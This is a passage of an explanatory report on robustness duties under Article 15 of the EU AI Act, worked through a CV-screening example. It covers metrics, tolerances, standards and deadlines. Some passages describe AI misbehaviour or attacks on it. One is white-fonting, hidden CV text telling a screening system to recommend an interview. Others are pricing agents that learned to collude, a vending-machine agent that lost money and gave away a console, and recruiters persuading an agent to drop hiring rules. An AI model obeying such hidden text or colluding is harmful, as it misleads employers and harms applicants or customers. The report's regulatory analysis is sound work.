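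In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) turn these rules into 488 questions for providers of recruitment systems. The team includes staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The questions include what numerical threshold corresponds to the appropriate level of robustness and why, whether the instructions explain how employers should handle a drop in performance, and whether the provider has checked that employers can follow that advice.

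After the sale, the provider has to monitor the system under a written plan. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) makes this plan part of the technical documentation and gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template. The system must also keep logs that support the monitoring. Monitoring can reveal changes that the company didn't think to include in N(c), such as a new version of a language model that it rents. Punzi and colleagues say that replacing the underlying model could count as a "substantial modification". The company might then need a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements.

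### The definition with the Act's terms

The Act supplies most parts of the definition of operational robustness, but leaves a decision to the provider in each.

| Part of the definition | What the Act supplies | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Task score, S | The accuracy metrics in the instructions for use | Which metrics to declare |
| Original context, c | The intended purpose, with its context and conditions of use | How broadly to describe the purpose |
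| Permitted changes, Δ and N(c) | "Errors, faults or inconsistencies" | Which ones to test, and how severe |
| Tolerance, m | A duty to set thresholds before testing | The number |

The company could try to make the test easier by declaring that its system is only for two-column CVs in English. The Act limits this tactic because its definition of intended purpose, which appears alongside the text of *Recital 74*, covers sales and promotional materials as well as the instructions and technical documentation. If the company promises in its brochure that the system can read any CV, the test should include one-column layouts.

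The Act and the definition differ more in the changes they cover. The Act's "errors, faults or inconsistencies" has no size limit, so it covers a register that is down all day as well as one that responds a few seconds late, whereas the definition covers only contexts close to the original one. The Act's wording also fits a one-column CV poorly, because the CV contains no error and no part of the system has broken. The company could call the difference between new layouts and the ones it tested an inconsistency, but that stretches the word.

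Nolte and colleagues equate the robustness requirement in paragraph 4 with what machine learning researchers call non-adversarial robustness, which includes resistance to noise and to shifts in the data. Paragraph 1 is a better basis for requiring stable performance under harmless variation, such as a new layout. A system that works well on one common layout and badly on another doesn't perform consistently, even though neither layout is an error.

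The choice of accuracy metric affects how robust a system appears, so they also call for research on "robustness hacking", which is analogous to choosing whichever fairness metric gives the best result. Article 9(8) offers some protection because the company has to choose its metrics before testing. But the company can still try several in private and then register the one with the best result for the official test.

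### When a safe stop lowers the score

Suppose the PDF software fails on 50 of the 500 CVs and produces blank pages. These 50 applicants are typical of the 500, so ten of them are suitable, and the system would normally judge 45 of them correctly. The company compares two versions of its system. The rejecting version treats a blank page as a weak application and rejects the applicant. The stopping version detects the blank page, makes no recommendation and sends the original file to a recruiter.

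| Version | Right answers | Score | Score drop | Result at m = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting | 405 + 40 = 445 | 0.89 | 0.01 | Pass |
| Stopping | 405 | 0.81 | 0.09 | Fail |

The rejecting version passes because most applicants are unsuitable, so it correctly rejects 40 of the 50 by accident. It also rejects ten suitable people without reading their applications. The stopping version fails the test even though it does what *Recital 75* describes. The binding text also supports stopping, because Article 15(4) mentions fail-safe plans.

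The rejecting version might also keep its score under every typing error, synonym and page layout that the company tries. Those tests leave the PDF software working, so they can't show what the system does with a blank page. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) translates Article 15 into a wider set of checks, including stress tests with extreme loads and unusual cases, checks for changes in the data over time, and "chaos engineering", in which testers deliberately cause faults in a setting that resembles real use.

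The company can report referrals separately from accuracy on the remaining cases, as with an agent that holds back applications while the register is down. The stopping version then refers 50 of the 500 applications (10%) and gets 405 of the other 450 right (90%). The company could also treat the recruiter as part of the system. If the recruiter gets 45 of the 50 referred applications right, the total returns to 450 correct out of 500, and the score hasn't dropped. Article 15(4) gives some support to this approach, since it covers organisational measures as well as technical ones.

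Both solutions depend on what happens after the system stops. A referral doesn't help an applicant if the recruiter never opens the file. Stopping can itself be dangerous, as when a driving system gives up control at motorway speed. A system that refers every case to a person makes no mistakes but is useless for its intended purpose. The company therefore has to test the fallback as well as the decision to stop. Punzi and colleagues include questions about when a recruitment system should abstain, how it alerts the people in charge, and what happens to the applications it processed before a malfunction stopped it.

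### How much weight "consistently" carries

The blank pages are a reason to treat a stable score as only one form of evidence for robustness. On this view, Article 15 is about preventing harm when something goes wrong, and a score is useful only to the extent that it reflects that harm. A provider would also need evidence from fault tests, such as how often the system detected the fault, what it did next and who was harmed by any mistake.

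The argument for giving stable scores more weight is based on the word "consistently", which occurs in both Article 15(1) and Article 9(6). A provider can't show that performance is consistent without measuring it under different conditions or at different times and comparing the results. Article 9(8) requires metrics and thresholds for the tests, and Article 13 requires a statement of the robustness that deployers can expect. A provider would find it hard to meet these duties by describing only its fail-safe plans. Tamponi and colleagues also find that stable performance is the principle behind the many definitions of robustness they survey. If the screening system's accuracy differed by ten points between two common layouts, it would be hard to call its performance consistent, even if it reliably stopped at blank pages.

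A system that stops safely can still perform "consistently", because performance under the Act means achieving the intended purpose. If the company's documentation describes a tool that assesses readable CVs and refers the rest, the tool performs consistently when it refers a blank page. On the most convincing reading, a stable score should therefore be the main evidence under the conditions in which the company has promised that the system will work. Once a component has broken or the system is outside those conditions, the harm it causes matters more than the score.

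Nolte and colleagues suggest defining consistent performance more exactly, as low variance over time. Variance measures how far a series of results spreads around its mean. Because paragraph 1 requires consistency "in those respects", the company would have to track its robustness as well as its accuracy. If reformatting lowers accuracy by 2 points in March and 9 points in September, robustness has varied even if accuracy on the original layout stayed at 90%.

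Low variance is not enough by itself, since a consistently bad system also has low variance but would probably miss the appropriate level. Variance also can't distinguish a steady decline from harmless fluctuation. Suppose accuracy falls by half a point a month, from 90% in January to 84.5% in December. The standard deviation is only about 1.7 points, almost the same as for a system that alternates between 85.5% and 89%. Comparing each month with the January baseline, with a tolerance of 3 points, would detect the decline in August. The definition of operational robustness is therefore a better guide than variance for monitoring after sale, if the company allows for the run-to-run variation that Nolte and colleagues also consider unavoidable.

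### Accidents and attacks

Nolte and colleagues read paragraph 4 of Article 15, on robustness, as covering unintentional causes, and paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, as covering intentional ones. The same change to a CV can then fall under either paragraph. White text on a white background is an error if the applicant's word processor left it there by accident, but an attack if the applicant added it to tell the system to recommend an interview. Punzi and colleagues also place the deliberate version, which they call white-fonting, among their cybersecurity questions.

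The wording mostly supports the division, since "errors" and "faults" suggest accidents, while "attempts" suggests intention. But paragraph 5 covers only attempts by unauthorised third parties. A recruiter who deliberately words a job description so that the system rejects older applicants is authorised to use it and hasn't made an error. Neither paragraph clearly covers this case, and the provider would have to deal with it as foreseeable misuse under its risk management duties.

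The division affects what the company has to prove. Nolte and colleagues point out that the EU Cybersecurity Act, an earlier law, counts accidents as cyberthreats, while the AI Act accepts certificates under that law as evidence of cybersecurity. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council added a second route for products that meet the conditions of another EU cybersecurity law. Both routes cover only the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. A certificate can therefore save the company work on hidden instructions, but the company still has to show that its system copes with ordinary layouts and a slow register.

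### "Appropriate" or "as resilient as possible"

Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, while paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". Nolte and colleagues reconcile the two by treating paragraph 4 as a more specific form of the general principle in paragraph 1. On this reading, "appropriate" robustness means being "as resilient as possible".

Taken literally, "as resilient as possible" might require the company to replace a system that gets 450 applications right with one that gets 442 right but ignores layout. A system that rejects every application would be even more resilient. Paragraph 1 prevents this by also requiring an appropriate level of accuracy. Nolte and colleagues add other limits from elsewhere in the Act. Article 8 takes account of the intended purpose and the state of the art, and Article 9 allows a balance between requirements and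 an acceptable remaining risk. With these limits, "as possible" means as far as a competent provider can go without sacrificing the system's purpose. The phrase still has some force. If a simple check could prevent the blank-page failure, it would be hard to argue that an average score within the tolerance excuses the company from adding one.

They also infer that the Act is stricter about robustness than about cybersecurity, because paragraph 5 requires systems only to be "resilient", without "as possible". They explain this by saying that accidents are mostly within the provider's control, while attacks are not. Both the inference and the explanation are open to doubt. A duty to be "as resilient as possible" can excuse a provider from what is impossible, unlike a plain duty to be resilient. And many of the accidents in paragraph 4 come from users and other systems. For example, the screening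 company doesn't control how applicants format their CVs or when someone else's register goes down.

### Whole systems and their parts

The Act's robustness requirement applies to whole systems, while machine learning researchers mostly test models. Besides its model, the screening system includes the PDF software, the database connection and the screen on which recruiters see the recommendations. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must assess each component and combine the results into a judgement about the system.

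This reading has some support for cybersecurity, because paragraph 5 names training data, pre-trained components and inputs separately, whereas paragraph 4 simply requires the system to be resilient. Combining separate results can also miss failures that occur only when two changes coincide, such as a new layout and a new PDF reader. Component tests help find the source of a problem, but the company also needs to test the system as a whole to show that it complies.

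If the company rents its language model, it remains responsible for the complete system but can't inspect all of it. The Act requires the company and the model's provider to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the company needs. Punzi and colleagues find that the documentation providers must give such customers is still limited to high-level information. More detailed documentation goes only to the authorities, and trade secrets can restrict what customers learn.

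The company can still measure a drop in performance by running its own tests before and after a change, but it may not be able to find the cause. Punzi and colleagues therefore include questions about failures in third-party systems, such as an outage or a model update that changes the outputs, and how the provider would detect and respond to each one. Suitable evidence includes version records, fallback mechanisms and monitoring for unusual outputs.

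### Agents

The Act has no separate category for AI agents. According to the European Commission's page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them. High-risk agents will have to meet the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

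The screening agent is high-risk because the company sells it for recruitment. Classification is less obvious for a general office agent that can also screen CVs. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the materials otherwise indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. If an employer changes the agent's purpose to recruitment, the employer can become the provider and take on the duties of Article 15. The original provider then has to share known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk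 one.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that accuracy is a poor measure for many agents because their tasks have no single right answer. For example, an agent that allocates limited housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. Measures of consistency that track how accuracy varies over time have the same problem. Gardhouse and colleagues consider robustness the most suitable of the Act's performance concepts because it concerns stable behaviour in changing conditions, but they find that the Act treats it too narrowly. The Act concentrates on technical faults, backups and fail-safe plans, and on feedback loops in systems that keep learning. It largely leaves out agents that change their objectives, pursue a goal in unintended ways or cause harm through long interactions with people.

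A vending machine run by Anthropic's Claude illustrates the problem. In the experiment's second round, with improved models and oversight, the agent did much better at Anthropic's offices. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. In the definition's terms, the system and its task stayed the same while the operating context changed. This failure did not require any component to break, so neither a backup nor a test of server outages would have revealed the weakness.

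Their other example is German petrol stations' pricing software, which researchers found had learned to collude and raise profit margins at customers' expense. The software performed well by the sellers' own measure, so a test of score stability would have missed the harm. It is also doubtful whether collusion counts as an error, fault or inconsistency. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the Act's reference to interaction with other systems could extend the robustness requirement to groups of agents.

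The Act's text allows a broader reading than the criticism by Punzi and colleagues implies. Under Article 15(4), providers "may" use redundancy, and Punzi and colleagues mark that sentence as not legally binding. Recital 75 gives safe interruption only as an example and refers to undesirable behaviour in general. A regulator could therefore expect the provider of a screening agent to test whether persistent recruiters can persuade it to abandon the hiring rules. But the binding requirement concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies, and a provider could reasonably object that the Act gave no warning of such a test.

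Gardhouse and colleagues see Article 9 as a partial remedy, since it requires providers to identify and manage risks throughout the system's life. It covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. But much of an agent's behaviour depends on the deployer, who decides which tools it can use and what it may do without permission. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the deployer's only duties related to performance are to keep logs and monitor the system.

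### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Article 55 applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which many other firms build into their own products. These models carry systemic risk, meaning that their capabilities could significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety or fundamental rights, and that the effects could spread widely. The Act presumes this risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

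Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues find no explicit duty of robustness against accidental causes, such as noisy or unfamiliar data. The wording of Article 55 supports this reading, because the evaluations it requires serve to identify and reduce systemic risks. A model that loses 2 points on reformatted CVs would be very unlikely to create such a risk.

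A voluntary Code of Practice explains how providers can meet these duties. Gardhouse and colleagues consider it better suited to agents than Article 15, because providers who follow it test models together with tools and look for unexpected behaviour. Every signatory must examine four risks, including loss of control over a model. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Code's safeguards will work as well against an agent that gradually adopts a bad strategy as against a single harmful request.

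A model provider that complies fully with Article 55 therefore has no duty to keep the model's answers stable when a CV's layout changes. Once the screening company builds the model into its product, Article 15 makes the company responsible for the result.

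## Standards, tests and deadlines under the Act

The Act sets out a procedure for the screening company to show that its system complies, but it does not specify robustness tests or pass marks. Lawmakers left those to technical standards, and the European standard on robustness is not finished.

### How a provider shows compliance

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider has to carry out a conformity assessment, document the results and put the CE mark on the product. The screening company can do the assessment itself. Among the systems in Annex III, only biometric ones currently involve an outside assessor, according to a recital in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026). So nobody outside the company has to look at its robustness tests before the first employer buys the system. If an authority asks for the tests later,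 the company has to defend its choice of changes, metric and tolerance.

A harmonised standard makes that defence much easier. The European standards organisations write it at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow them has to justify every choice, such as a tolerance of 3 points.

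Standards also affect whether some manufacturers can assess their own products. Some EU product laws allow this if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer of a product that is a high-risk AI system can do so only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. If neither covers robustness by the time the rules apply, these manufacturers will need an outside assessor.

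### The new dates

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the areas in Annex III, which include recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council gave reasons that included late standards, late guidance and delays in setting up national authorities. The Omnibus regulation is dated 8 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, gives 29 May as the adoption date, but the regulation's footnotes date Parliament's vote to 16 June and the Council's to 29 June.

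Article 15 will not apply directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must now write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

A system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. This gives the screening company a reason to start selling before December 2027 and then avoid changing the system. If replacing a faulty PDF reader counted as a significant change, the repaired system would have to comply with Article 15.

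### Where the robustness standard stands

The Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards in May 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced a temporary shortcut. If a draft passes the Enquiry, the stage at which national members and others comment on it, the organisations publish it without a final vote and deal with the comments in the next version. This saves time, but an objection that a robustness test is too vague, for example, would have no effect until after publication.

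The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work. Following it therefore creates no presumption that the provider's system is robust. The Commission announced the standard's citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Luxembourg's Portail Qualité reports that the responsible committee has published 18 standards and related documents and has 35 in development.

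CEN and CENELEC originally planned to cover robustness in the draft European standard prEN 18229-2, the second part of the AI trustworthiness framework series. An older entry in *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards institute DIN, lists Part 2's subject as accuracy and robustness. The Serbian standards institute, ISS, records that comments on this version closed on 6 January 2026.

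The plan has since changed. DIN now lists a new draft of Part 2 for January 2027. Its title still contains "Accuracy and robustness", but its abstract describes a document on transparency. Accuracy has moved to a new Part 4, which DIN lists as a project begun on 4 August 2026, with no draft listed. The abstract of Part 4 in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* mentions accuracy but not robustness.

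In the new layout, robustness appears only in the title of Part 2, and that title is probably out of date. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* reports that the Commission's request lists accuracy and robustness separately, so robustness may get its own part. But these entries do not show which part will contain the robustness requirements or what stage those requirements have reached.

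The quality management standard gives a rough idea of how long a robustness standard might take. CEN and CENELEC announced the Enquiry for the quality management standard in late October 2025, and the Commission cited the standard about a year later. If a robustness draft entered its Enquiry in January 2027 and took equally long, the Commission would cite it around the time the rules for Annex III systems start to apply. A draft that entered its Enquiry later would probably miss that date.

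The amended Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include the robustness requirement. It sets no deadline for these guidelines, but it does set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on combining the Act with product laws. In July 2026, lawmakers still counted guidance among the things that were late. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification help a provider decide whether its system is high-risk, but not how robust it has to be.

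The Commission has also proposed cutting the average time to set a standard from six years to four and clarifying when common specifications can serve as a back-up, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). In November 2026, the European Ombudswoman asked the Commission for more openness about the AI standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

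### Two definitions from ISO and IEC

In the meantime, providers can use the definitions and test methods in international ISO and IEC standards. These standards create no presumption of conformity unless Europe adopts them and the Commission cites them.

ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary for AI, has the same "any circumstances" definition of robustness as the 24029 series. In a draft of Part 3 of that series, on testing neural networks with statistical methods, ISO/IEC (2025) also defines stability as the ability "to produce invariant output under specified perturbations on input".

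| | Robustness | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| What has to hold | The level of performance | The output |
| Under which changes | Any circumstances | Specified changes to the input |
| Permitted movement | Not specified | None |
| Result for the reformatted CVs | The score falls from 0.90 to 0.88 | 50 of 500 answers change |

The first definition is about scores, while the second is about answers and is stricter than output stability with a tolerance, because it would not allow even one changed recommendation.

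A system's score can also change when the mix of inputs changes, even if its answer to each input stays the same. The draft gives the example of a speech recogniser designed for equal numbers of men and women but used by a group that is 80% male. Suppose it gets 95% of men's sentences right and 85% of women's. Its score is 90% with equal numbers and 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 85 = 93% with the new group. The draft counts such a difference as a robustness concern, although the individual inputs have not been altered. For the screening company, the equivalent would be an employer whose applicants are more likely to have foreign degrees than those in the test set.

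The draft makes "any circumstances" more manageable by distinguishing conditions inside the system's intended domain from those outside it. For a speech recogniser intended for the German spoken in Germany, background noise and rare words are inside the domain, while Austrian German is outside. Testing the system on Austrian German lets users know what to expect if they use it for that variety, but doesn't commit the developer to making it work.

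### Statistical, formal and empirical methods

The first part of the 24029 series is an overview of methods. Europe adopted it in December 2023, according to Genorma's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023), but only as a technical report. Tamponi and colleagues summarise its three kinds of method, each of which the screening company could use:

- Statistical methods compare performance on altered and unaltered cases, as in the fall from 450 right answers to 440.
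- Formal methods prove that a property holds throughout a range of inputs, such as every value between four and six years of experience.
- Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. For example, experienced recruiters could use the system for a week and note any recommendations that look wrong.

Part 2 of the series covers formal methods and Part 3 covers statistical ones. One of the measures in Part 3 is the performance drop, which is the score drop under another name. The draft sets out how to use such measures during a system's life:

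1. When planning the system, the developer lists the changes it should withstand, with their type, range and strength, and sets thresholds. If it is too early for that, the developer sets them during development, after measuring baseline performance.
2. Before release, the developer measures the performance drop for each change separately, where possible, and then tests meaningful combinations.
3. If the system moves to different hardware or software, the developer checks that it still meets the thresholds.
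4. While the system is in use, the developer regularly collects new, representative data and applies the same thresholds, with more frequent tests where the risks are higher.

The second step would detect changes that do more damage together than separately, and the third would detect rounding differences between chips. The developer can fairly set a threshold after measuring the baseline, since the baseline doesn't show how far the score will fall. The developer has to justify each threshold in the documentation.

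The draft, which may still change, covers only neural networks, so it would apply to the screening system's language model but not directly to the certificate register or any hand-written hiring rules.

### The Spanish guideline

Spain's AI supervisory agency has published more practical advice, based on a pilot with companies. AESIA's *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025) is not legally binding, and the agency plans to update it as European standards develop. It recommends six steps for assessing robustness: set objectives and metrics, plan experiments, run them, analyse the results, interpret them, and decide whether the system is robust enough. If it isn't, the provider changes the objectives, metrics, experiments or data, depending on what caused the problem, and repeats the process until the system reaches its goal.

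Repeatedly testing and adjusting a system can improve it, but a pass after many attempts is weak evidence that the system is robust. A system exactly at the limit of its tolerance has up to a 5% chance of passing an equivalence test by luck. At 5% per attempt, the chance of at least one pass in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The screening company should therefore use one set of applications to improve the system and keep another for a single final test.

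Many of the measures AESIA recommends deal with failures. A system should alert the people responsible when its robustness falls below the documented level, and shut down automatically if nobody responds within a safe time. Providers should keep back-up copies of data and models, preferably in another location, and test the system on hardware equivalent to what it will use in practice. Deployers should learn to read the robustness metrics and report errors.

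One of the guideline's two running examples is a system that ranks employees for promotion. Some employees have less information on file than others and may rank lower as a result. The provider adds a list of employees with less information than average, so that staff can fill in the gaps. It also adds an alternative ranking that estimates the missing information from employees with complete files. The list is the safer measure, because the alternative ranking depends partly on other employees' records. For the screening company, the equivalent would be a list of CVs from which the PDF software extracted unusually little text.

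The other example is a system that detects false police reports. The tester takes equal numbers of true and false reports, randomly changes 5% of the words in each and studies how the system responds. Random changes can alter a report's meaning, so the tester would also have to check that the labels are still correct.

An annex lists many metrics, including balanced accuracy, the F1 score and Cohen's kappa, most of which measure performance in a single condition. A provider can use these to assess robustness only by comparing scores before and after a change. For example, the agency treats a lower Hamming loss, the share of labels a system gets wrong, as a sign of greater robustness. But a system whose loss rises from 2% to 8% after a change is less stable than one whose loss stays at 10%, even though its loss is lower throughout.

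AESIA recommends that providers document how to obtain and interpret each robustness metric, the permitted ranges of inputs, outputs and settings, the expected response time, and any known conflicts with other goals, such as privacy. Providers should update these records after retraining the model or changing the operating context. The records should also state the minimum acceptable value of each metric, but the guideline's advice on measures, metrics and documentation gives no numerical minimums. The 5% in the police example is the size of the change, not a permitted loss of performance.

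### General standards or one for each sector

Tamponi and colleagues argue that a single general standard can't supply such numbers. "Robustness of what" depends on which mistakes matter. A filter that selects safe videos for children should have high precision, because showing a harmful video does more harm than hiding a harmless one. A system that detects shoplifters may need high recall instead, if the shop can tolerate false alarms. "Robustness to what" depends on the use case, the data and the type of model.

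They compare two studies of image classifiers that detect disease. Both classifiers were convolutional networks, a common design for images, and both studies measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In the first study, researchers tested a classifier that looked for kidney cancer in tissue images. They used six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths, and also counted how often the attacks succeeded. In the second, researchers trained a classifier to look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and tested it on other X-rays from that hospital and on a collection from the United States.

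The comparison is only weak evidence that every application needs its own standard. It shows that similar systems can undergo very different tests, but each system may need the other's test too. The kidney classifier was also trained and tested on images from different sources, and nothing about X-rays rules out an attack. A hospital using either system would want to know about both risks.

Their criticism of the existing standards is more convincing. These standards describe methods in general terms, concentrate on neural networks and leave providers to choose the changes, metrics and thresholds. But the Commission's request calls for specifications for particular sectors and uses where relevant, and for at least a range of technical options with guidance on applying them.

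Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards that would define shared terms and principles, and sector standards that would list the relevant changes, their causes and possible remedies. A recruitment standard, for example, might list common CV templates, typing errors, unfamiliar foreign qualifications and blank pages produced by PDF software. The standards organisations would also maintain a repository of recommended tests and benchmarks, and providers could propose additions between official updates.

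The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) prefers a few general standards, with sector rules only where strictly necessary. Tamponi and colleagues consider it hardly feasible for standards that general to also give providers the clear instructions the JRC wants. They accept that general standards are more efficient to develop and easier to maintain. These advantages matter when even the general standard on robustness is late. General standards would also let a company that sells one language model to both hospitals and employers follow a single set of instructions for that component.

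The two positions are easier to reconcile if the standard separates the method from the details that depend on the sector. The calculation of a score drop and its confidence interval is the same for CVs and X-rays, so a general standard could prescribe it exactly. It could also require every provider to state its score, permitted changes, context and tolerance. The list of changes and the tolerance depend on the sector. These could first be set out in a shared list of tests, which is quicker to produce than a full standard. Someone independent would need to review the entries, because providers could otherwise propose tests that their own systems already pass.

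The Digital Omnibus moves slightly towards sector rules by requiring the Commission to request standards that help manufacturers comply with the Act and EU product law together. This should help makers of medical devices more than the screening company, because recruitment software is classed as high-risk for its use, not as a regulated product.

### A specimen statement

Without a harmonised standard, the company can still state its claim in a form that employers and authorities can check. This example uses the results for the reformatted CVs and assumes that the company set its tolerance before the test.

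| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Score | Share of applications with the right recommendation: 450 of 500 (90.0%) on the original CVs |
| Changes | Conversion from two columns to one, with dates moved to the left margin and the wording unchanged. The claim excludes other layouts, typing errors and paraphrases |
| Context | Typed CVs for office jobs, with the versions of the language model and PDF software named in the documentation |
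| Tolerance | 3 percentage points in either direction, averaged over applications. At 100,000 applications a year, a drop of this size means 3,000 more wrong recommendations |
| Evidence | One run per CV and layout: 440 of 500 right (88.0%) after the change, with 30 new errors and 20 corrections. Change in score: −2.0 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −4.3 to +0.3 |
| Conclusion | The test does not show that the score stays within the tolerance |

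The company can't use this result to advertise the system as robust, but it should still tell employers about the drop. It could repeat the test with far more CVs, or improve how the system reads one-column layouts and then test it on new applications.
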